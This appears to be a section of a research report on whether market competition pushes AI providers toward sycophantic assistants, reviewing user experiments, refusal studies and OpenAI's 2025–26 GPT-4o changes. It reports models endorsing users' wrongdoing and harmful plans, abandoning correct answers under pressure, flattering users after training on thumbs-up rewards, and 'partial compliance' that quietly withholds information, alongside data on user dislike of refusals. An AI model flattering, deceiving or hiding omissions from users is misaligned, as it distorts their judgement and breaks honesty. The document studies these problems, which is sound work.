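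The theorems also assume that providers commit to their rules and choose them strategically. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, object that an AI adviser can't commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. They prefer a "cheap talk" model, in which an adviser sees the facts and then says whatever suits it. They tested eight language models, giving each a number between 0 and 1 and a stated incentive to make a listener guess too high.

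Cheap-talk theory predicts vague answers, but the models mostly gave the true number plus their bias. On average, their messages preserved 82% to 96% of the information, compared with the 18% to 53% possible under the theory. These averages exclude one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, but one who doesn't will guess too high. The experiment suggests that models don't automatically pursue an incentive as cleverly as the agents in the theorems do, though a provider could train them to.

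Collina and colleagues defend the commitment assumption as realistic because retraining a model is expensive, but they accept that it will become less realistic as AI agents keep more memory between conversations. They also acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that even finding one provider's best response to its rivals can be computationally intractable, so real providers may never reach the outcomes the theorems describe.

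### What if consulting several assistants is costly?

Theorems 1 and 5 assume that the user consults every assistant before each decision, and that doing so takes no money or effort. Few people will do that for an ordinary question, even if they pay for more than one service. Under Theorem 6, the user only has to compare the assistants once and then keep using the best one.

Even a single comparison of providers can take many interactions. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, the number of interactions sufficient to guarantee an average benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms, because users have to test each one separately. Adding providers makes it more likely that the user's interests lie in the hull, but it also makes it harder for the user to find the provider that serves them best. A business can test providers once on behalf of thousands of employees, whereas a person at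 home usually can't share the effort that widely.

### What if a provider can change what its users want?

The proofs use a single utility function to compare the user's utility before and after a provider switches to honest advice. If conversations change what the user wants, as they might when providers retrain on their users' reactions, no single function applies to both cases.

A provider can even make the guarantee hold while defeating its purpose. Suppose that provider A gradually persuades doctors to value its brand as much as it does. Their utility is now identical to provider A's, so it lies in the hull with no error. By the doctors' new standard, the ideal is to prescribe drug A to everyone, so the guarantee still holds even though 40 of the 100 patients get the wrong drug.

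A user who has grown used to an assistant's praise is in a similar position. If they test several assistants and keep the one they like best, as in Theorem 6, they may choose the most flattering one and be satisfied with it. Personalization increases this risk, because the memory that lets a provider tailor honest advice also helps it learn which praise works on the user.

### What if every provider wants users to stay?

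Unlike drug companies, which want doctors to prescribe different drugs, AI providers may all want users to keep talking. If every provider has that bias, no weighted average removes it. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes another source of shared bias in the human ratings used in training, which often favour agreement and confident writing over correctness. Providers that train on similar ratings would lean towards sycophancy even if none profited from it.

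A small bias shared by all providers can harm the user only a little. Suppose each provider's utility equals the user's plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for time the user spends talking without benefit. The constant c can offset half of the bonus, which leaves ε at 0.15, so the user loses at most 0.3. This maximum loss grows in proportion to the bonus, and the guarantee becomes empty only when the bonus is as large as the difference between the user's best and worst outcomes.

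A shared bias can also protect other people. If every provider strongly prefers that nobody attacks a hospital's computers, a criminal's utility lies outside the hull and the theorems' guarantees don't cover the criminal. But diversity among providers can help dangerous users as well as honest ones, since a provider that didn't mind such attacks could bring the hull closer to the criminal's utility.

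One provider with the opposite incentive could restore the guarantee for ordinary users. A provider that charges a flat fee might prefer shorter conversations because they use less computing. If useless talk were worth −0.1 to this provider and +0.3 to its rivals, a weight of 0.75 on this provider and 0.25 on the rest would cancel the bias. But this provider also needs subscribers to renew. If they renew because they are attached to their assistant, the provider gains from attachment too, and the biases no longer cancel.

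## Do users prefer assistants that flatter and avoid those that refuse?

People generally prefer a flattering assistant to one that tells them they are wrong, but there is little evidence that they want more flattery than ordinary assistants already provide. Researchers have tested this by giving people assistants with different instructions and recording which ones they rate higher or choose again. The results matter to providers because, if users dislike flattery, training on their ratings should reduce it, and a provider that limits flattery loses nothing. In these experiments, safety means giving the user honest advice. Users also tend to dislike refusals, which mostly protect other people.

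### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants side with their users. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. When users described harmful plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, 47% of the replies that took a side supported the plan.

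The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a model whose replies either supported them or expressed disapproval.

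People whose model took their side in the live chat rated the quality of its answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They trusted its competence 0.43 points more and its integrity 0.45 points more, and were 0.61 points more inclined to return with similar questions. The differences on all of these measures were larger for the imagined quarrels.

The live chat also left the flattered participants 1.03 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so the disapproving model may have been unfair to some people. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because forum users had already judged who was at fault, and participants still rated the worse advice higher.

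Participants rewarded being told that they were right, not a friendly tone. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied warmth separately from agreement, and a warmer, more human style did not significantly affect how participants rated the model's quality or whether they wanted to use it again. Participants often called the flattering model "objective", "fair" or "honest", so some may have mistaken its agreement for good judgement.

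These experiments can't show whether people like approval or dislike disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they had found that readers often took neutral replies as mild approval.

### A choice between three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral assistant among their three. Because ordinary models already lean towards agreement, they had a model write an answer and then removed any validating language in a second step. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. The five studies had 3,075 participants.

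In the study that most resembles a market, 500 people described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled assistants. A sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, another was neutral and the third challenged them. The sycophantic assistant was the one that 54.6% of people most wanted to keep talking to, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

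The result also means that 45.4% of people preferred an assistant that didn't flatter them. A provider that offers everyone the same assistant would still have a reason to make it flattering, but a rival could find many customers for a more candid one.

People chose something different from what they had said they wanted from AI. In a separate study, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be when they discussed a personal problem. They wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI system, while practical information mattered about equally from both. In a third study, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher on understanding and validation, by 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, but not significantly higher on information.

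Sycophantic assistants also kept their appeal with repeated use. The longest study followed 1,364 people in four groups. Three groups talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, respectively, 12 times over three weeks, and the fourth used none. People with the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people with the other two. Most of these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over that time. Only the feeling of being understood grew, and it also grew, more slowly, with the neutral assistant.

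This weakly supports the idea that exposure to flattery makes people want more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation and never retrained the models, so a real assistant with a memory could have a larger effect. By the end, the group using the sycophantic assistant was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the group using the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of seven), although both spent about the same amount of time with other people.

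About 84% of participants with an assistant completed all 12 sessions, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Participants received payment for taking part and a $10 bonus for finishing, so flattery might still affect retention among customers who have to pay for an assistant themselves.

### When more flattery adds nothing

The neutral and disapproving assistants in these experiments are unlike those most people use. A provider deciding whether to make its product more flattering needs to know how a more flattering version compares with the current one.

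In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to invest, how much to give to a stranger, or what a company would earn. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary assistant, or after chatting with one that had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

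The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. Across both versions, an average of 65% wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version than for the ordinary one.

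The differences in ratings are tiny but statistically significant. The difference in choices is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 5% to 10% of the time. But participants had some reason to choose carefully, because the researchers carried out one of the choices for a random 1% of them. None of the three measures suggests that extra flattery would win customers.

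The model affected participants' preferences more than flattery did. Without knowing which model was which, they rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful and 0.12 points more enjoyable than the older GPT-4o, and chose it again 5.6 percentage points more often. For decisions of this kind, a provider would gain more from a better model than from any change in how much the model flatters users.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, the objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people discussed three topics with one version: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

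In a separate test without participants, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answers to factual questions. The ratings below are on five-point scales:

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Respectfulness, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
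| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

Naveed and Fain found that people clearly liked the ordinary version better than the objective one and trusted it more, by 0.52 points. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the ordinary version did not significantly raise its ratings, and the share of correct answers under pressure fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. However, with only about 50 people using each version, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

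The lower ratings for the objective version may be due to how it expressed disagreement, because the instructions changed its tone as well as its willingness to agree. Despite the lower ratings, participants talked to it for about as long as to the others, averaging 3.57 exchanges per topic compared with 3.28 for the strongly sycophantic version.

In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about a noisy neighbour, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails were of about the same quality whichever version people used, so the flattering feedback did not noticeably harm or improve this simple kind of work.

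### How the findings fit together

The findings look contradictory until one compares what each flattering assistant was up against:

| Experiment | Subject | Comparison | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Sycophantic or disapproving | Sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | Sycophantic (54.6%) |
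| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Ordinary or objective | Ordinary |
| Naveed and Fain | Public policy | Sycophantic or ordinary | No clear preference |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Economic decisions | More sycophantic or ordinary | Ordinary, slightly |

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Their experiment therefore resembles a comparison between an ordinary assistant and an unusually critical one. Users preferred the ordinary one, as they did in Naveed and Fain's study. Conlon and Schwardmann started from the ordinary level of flattery and increased it. The results are consistent if people's liking for an assistant rises with flattery up to roughly the current level and then stops rising.

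In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) asked people to judge replies with five levels of validation. As validation increased, trust and perceived competence rose at first, then fell when the validation became excessive.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Someone who earns a bonus for an accurate forecast has a reason to want a correction, while someone who has just fallen out with a friend may mainly want sympathy. But policy questions, like personal conflicts, have no agreed answer, and extra sycophancy did not raise ratings there. None of these experiments compares an ordinary assistant with a more flattering one on personal conflicts, where extra flattery seems most likely to raise ratings.

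A provider appears to lose nothing in ratings by declining to make its assistant more flattering. Removing the flattery that is already there, however, could lower ratings by about half a point out of five, unless the provider finds a more likeable way for the assistant to disagree.

People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many ChatGPT users found flattery irritating and thought it made the assistant less credible, although some had come to depend on its validation and compared this to an addiction. Flattery is harder to notice while discussing one's own quarrel, as the participants who called a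 flattering model "objective" illustrate.

Researchers also use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, note that the term covers agreeing with false claims, praising people excessively and withholding criticism. A user could easily resent an assistant that opens every reply with a compliment but welcome one that quietly takes their side.

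### Do people like agreement or mistake it for accuracy?

People might rate an agreeable answer highly because they enjoy agreement, or because they believe they are right and so think the assistant is right too. Showing people the facts when they are wrong would reduce the reward for flattery only in the second case.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial that could separate the two explanations. They planned to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI response to each of 30 questions with up to five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating the response and half afterwards. If participants who already knew the correct answer still gave more stars to wrong responses that agreed with them, they would be rewarding agreement itself.

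The trial also measures how much participants would pay for an AI that matches their ratings, which would come closer to a market price for sycophancy than any existing experiment. The researchers scheduled it for May 2026 but do not appear to have published results. The registration mentions a pilot with effects of at least 0.62 standard deviations but does not give their direction.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that distinguishes numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer closer to what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery and reassurance. The researchers plan to vary both and measure how people's decisions change. A nervous new employee, for example, might benefit from a reassuring tone as long as the figures stay correct. The researchers have not reported findings.

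### Votes and the training of models

Experiments with specially instructed assistants can exaggerate the pressure on providers, because providers mostly see votes between ordinary answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such votes favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and their colleagues work or have worked at Meta, which trains its own models.

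One source of data was Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The analysis covered 12,759 comparisons in which the user had made some claim. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4% of them, less agreeable in 19.8% and equally agreeable in the other 51.8%.

Much of this preference was harmless, because an assistant should agree with correct claims. The gap was much wider, at 23.4 points, when users made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. It was also wider when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points). Users therefore favored agreement most strongly in some of the cases where bad advice could do the most harm. However, the two answers usually came from different models, so the winner may also have been better in other ways.

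The preference for agreeable answers almost disappeared in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries that was designed to capture diverse values. The overall gap was only 1.5 points, and for invalid moral claims, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. A provider can therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing whom it asks and how it collects their votes, even if its customers' tastes stay the same.

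Votes may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models were already highly sycophantic before training on preferences between answers. This training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

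On a measure of how often a model echoes a user's stated opinion, the families scored 71% to 72% after training on general text alone. Further training on example answers raised the scores to between 80% and 92%. Yang and colleagues conclude that this echoing may be due more to developers' choice of training material than to users' preferences. But these were small research models that had not been repeatedly retrained on customers' ratings, so the results don't show how such retraining affects commercial products.

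### Are assistants becoming more sycophantic?

If competition strongly rewarded flattery, we would expect newer models to flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend by sending the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Each message described one of their decision tasks and said which way the user was leaning. They counted how many considerations in each reply supported that leaning and how many opposed it.

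Every model gave more support than opposition. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the rise has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version that participants liked slightly less. Flattering or agreeable language also showed no significant trend.

These results could mean that providers have already settled near the level of flattery users like best, that they are holding back, or that flattery has little effect on sales. The comparison is a limited guide to finished products because Conlon and Schwardmann told the models to keep replies to about two sentences, and the messages concerned economic decisions, not relationships or self-esteem. The models also knew nothing about the user beyond the message.

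Commercial assistants increasingly remember their users, which could make them more sycophantic even if the underlying models stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a user profile placed just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A test that sends every model the same anonymous message would not detect this increase.

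### What a refusal costs

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how 480 people reacted to different ways of refusing a request. Each participant read a request along with a motive for making it. For example, someone might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, or want to rework them to offend certain groups. The participant then saw one of five kinds of reply:

- a flat refusal, such as "I can't answer that"
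- a refusal that gives a reason
- a refusal that offers a related, safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out the details someone would need to act on it
- a full answer

Participants preferred full answers even when the researchers had assigned them a harmful motive. The motive had almost no effect on their reactions, which depended mainly on whether the reply matched their expectations. Because they were playing a role and there was no real victim, the experiment shows how a refusal feels to the person receiving it, not what that person thinks assistants should do in general.

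Among the replies that withheld information, partial compliance did best, reducing negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A provider could therefore protect third parties while annoying users much less than it would by refusing outright. But partial compliance works partly by hiding the refusal, since the reply seems cooperative and doesn't disclose that anything is missing. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses could mistake a deliberately vague answer for a complete one. Partial compliance can thus protect third parties but make the assistant less honest with the user. The assistant could avoid this by admitting that it is leaving out details, but that might bring back some of the annoyance.

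Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely replied in this way, and that six of the scoring models used in training rated such replies lower than users did. Some of users' dislike of refusals may therefore come from how providers train models to refuse, not from the protection itself.

Real users penalize refusals as well. Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025) examined votes in Chatbot Arena and found that ethical refusals won much less often than ordinary answers, and also did worse than refusals for technical reasons. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

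Refusals are likely to hurt a provider more in Chatbot Arena votes than in lost customers. Arena users see the refusal next to another model's answer, while a person with only one assistant doesn't know whether a rival would have helped and has to make an effort to find out. This difference likely doesn't apply to people who keep several assistants open.

Users are also more satisfied with a refusal that comes with an explanation when the assistant doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with the refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies in which people preferred refusals that gave reasons and offered alternatives.

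Participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, whether or not the study included explanations. This is a problem for any provider that trains on immediate ratings, because an assistant that admits ignorance can score worse than one that makes something up. But people who encountered refusals were about as satisfied with the assistant's other answers as people who encountered none, so a provider whose assistant seldom refuses may lose little overall.

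### What people say they want and what they would pay for

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. Yet participants in their own experiment gave their lowest ratings to the version of the assistant that was best at sticking to the truth. Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers, because they measured accuracy in a separate test that participants never saw. People can sincerely want the truth and still rate a less truthful assistant higher if they can't see the difference.

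Ratings only partly reveal which assistants people prefer to use, because a high rating doesn't commit anyone to using the assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's was the only experiment on flattery in which choosing between assistants had a consequence, and that consequence was one short conversation for a few participants. Live tests of ChatGPT are closer to market conditions because real users could stay or leave.

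Choice experiments can estimate how much people would pay for a product's features by asking them to choose between plans with different features and prices. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants for the company Profound. Each respondent made six choices between two hypothetical plans, and could choose neither. The plans varied in price and in whether people would review the conversations, the provider would train on them, and answers would contain sponsored content.

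Users put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. They valued data protection more when the task was more sensitive. This suggests that some people would pay for a feature that protects them, although the plans were hypothetical and nobody had to spend money. Zou also found that almost everyone worried about privacy, but whether they acted on that worry depended on whether they knew what their provider did with their data.

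Researchers do not seem to have run a similar experiment on safety, for instance by testing what people would pay for an assistant that flatters less or is harder for criminals to misuse. Demand for privacy is a poor guide to demand for safety, because privacy benefits the customer who pays for it and is easy to describe in a list of features. Most aspects of safety lack one or both of these advantages.

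People don't necessarily use the provider they trust more, either. Among people in Zou's survey who ranked both assistants, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, but Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT. Of Claude's users, 76% placed it among the three providers they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou infers that people come to trust Claude by using it, although people who already trusted it may also have been more likely to start using it.

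A survey that only offered people a less flattering assistant would probably overstate demand for one. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study said they looked to friends rather than AI for validation, but most of those who tried three assistants picked the one that validated them. In a more reliable test, people would use a candid and a flattering assistant for several weeks, see how the advice turned out, and then be asked to pay for the one they wanted to keep.

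## What happened when ChatGPT became more and then less flattering?

Between the spring of 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering, then less flattering, then warmer again, and both the company and journalists documented the changes in unusual detail. In most of the experiments on flattery, people rated an assistant that researchers had given them, whereas ChatGPT's users could also complain, cancel or switch to Google. Safety here means protecting users from praise that distorts their judgement and from harmful attachment to an assistant.

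### How GPT-4o became popular

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) attributes much of its popularity to how OpenAI trained it. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

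Early versions that relied heavily on this training were hardly better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests. But when OpenAI anonymously entered one of these versions on LM Arena (also known as Chatbot Arena), where users vote on chatbots' answers, it did far better than expected.

The training also brought people back to ChatGPT more often. A person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the increase in daily users was a "'wow' bump", but no figure is public. Some employees had warned that relying too much on users' preferences could make the model unsafe.

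### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the company's April 25 update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward for answers that users would give a thumbs-up.

Training combines several reward signals into one score, so a new signal reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen even if the main signal still favours candour:

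| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Score with 20% weight on thumbs | Score with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training makes candid answers more likely with the lower weight and flattering ones more likely with the higher weight. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and it thinks the other changes may have contributed too. In some cases, for example, the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse.

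The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests of the best few on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it the next day. OpenAI has not published the size of either difference.

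The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

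OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against some employees' feeling that the model was slightly off. It trusted the results and released HH. The release showed the weakness of the retraining loop in practice, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers and came back, and flattery improved both.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

Users began complaining almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

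The public hated a version that test users had liked. This can happen because an A/B test counts the clicks and visits of everyone in it, including people who barely notice the tone, while public complaints come from people who care enough to post. People on social media could also see ChatGPT calling thousands of others geniuses, which makes the compliment less convincing.

OpenAI has not published usage figures for those few days, so there is no public evidence that the flattery drove people away. The visible damage was to the company's reputation. The update was available too briefly to show whether people would have tired of the praise or come to expect it.

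The withdrawal removed only the most obvious flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. GG was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. Going back further would have made ChatGPT less flattering but also less capable, so OpenAI faced an alignment tax, at least until it could train a new model.

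GG remained the default through the spring and much of the summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Families sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting engagement before safety. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises, and whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

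An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and troubled people may simply use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that measures success by how often people return may count some of its most vulnerable users as highly satisfied.

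*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but not if they get used to it. OpenAI later made a more useful promise to test for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

### GPT-5 and the protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Independent tests supported its claim to have made ChatGPT safer. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

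That month, Platformer reported that GPT-5 was also clearly better at coding and creative writing, and often faster. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as soon as GPT-5 came out, and many users were furious. One wrote to Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend".

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says that OpenAI changed course within 24 hours because of requests from paying customers. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them but not for free users, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding how long to keep it.

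The protest was about more than flattery. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model, and had also preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Some might have accepted the same change with a few months' notice. People can also miss a friendly tone without wanting an assistant to endorse bad ideas, and laboratory experiments have found that warmth and agreement affect users differently.

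OpenAI had now twice reversed a decision within days, in April after people complained about flattery and in August after people complained about losing a flattering model. The same person could have made both complaints. Someone who finds it ridiculous to hear that a soggy cereal café has potential may still miss an assistant that was kind about their divorce. The complaints may also have come from two groups of users, each of which objected when OpenAI took away the behavior it preferred.

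### The "Code Orange" memo

OpenAI released an update to GPT-5 on October 3, developed with more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company also began testing for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the assistant.

That same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Employees with access to the message told the Times that Turley had warned of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had declared another Code Orange in the spring, about sycophancy.

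The memo is the clearest evidence that competition put pressure on OpenAI's restraint. Turley could see A/B tests and retention figures that outsiders can't, so the view that GPT-5 was failing to connect deserves some weight. But Turley did not necessarily mean that users wanted more flattery, since an assistant can also fail to connect because it is dull, preachy or too quick to recommend a helpline.

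In mid-October, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as candid, quirky or friendly. OpenAI also planned to allow adults to have erotic conversations, which its policies had banned.

In early December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. He called for improving ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. OpenAI's plans had changed since the spring, but it was still training on what users like. It said that it had adjusted its training so that such signals would not become too powerful, and that it balances them against expert reviews and safety systems.

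No public data show whether daily users rose by the 5% Turley wanted. OpenAI missed a more ambitious goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### Warmer models and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI used the complaints about GPT-5 to design its successors. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had more personality, offered a "Friendly" style, and let users adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. These options let OpenAI satisfy people who want a warm assistant without imposing one on everybody. They also leave the choice partly to the users who may be most at risk, since a person who is becoming dependent on ChatGPT has a strong motive to make it warmer.

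On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its new models now offered what people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers could keep using the model through the API.

Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users complained that GPT-5.2's safeguards discouraged the relationships they had formed with the older model. Others used the API to build their own replacements.

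### How many people wanted GPT-4o back?

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. OpenAI didn't say which users it was counting. If it meant all 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000.

Either number of people could flood a podcast's chat while having little effect on ChatGPT's total use. If they all paid $20 a month for a standard ChatGPT Plus subscription, they would bring in between $24 million and $192 million a year. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's advertising business alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $3 billion a year.

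But 0.1% understates how many people liked GPT-4o. Only paying users could still choose it, and if about one in twelve users paid, as in late 2026, then about 1.2% of paying users chose it each day. They had to switch to it deliberately, and others who liked it had probably left or got used to the newer models since August. Someone who used it once a week would count in the daily figure on only one day in seven.

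It is also a poor measure of demand for warmth, because GPT-5.2 had a friendly setting. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people use it. If millions do, the protesters were an unusually attached part of a much larger group that OpenAI kept by copying the tone they liked. If few do, OpenAI could have ignored most of the complaints with little harm to its business.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. There is no comparable public figure from before GPT-5, so the estimate can't show whether the less flattering model reduced attachment.

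### Did ChatGPT lose users because it flattered them less?

OpenAI has not published retention figures for any of these changes. Its totals for weekly users are a rough substitute:

| Date | Weekly users | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | 800 million | GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | 800 million | GPT-5.2 |
| Early December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | Later models |

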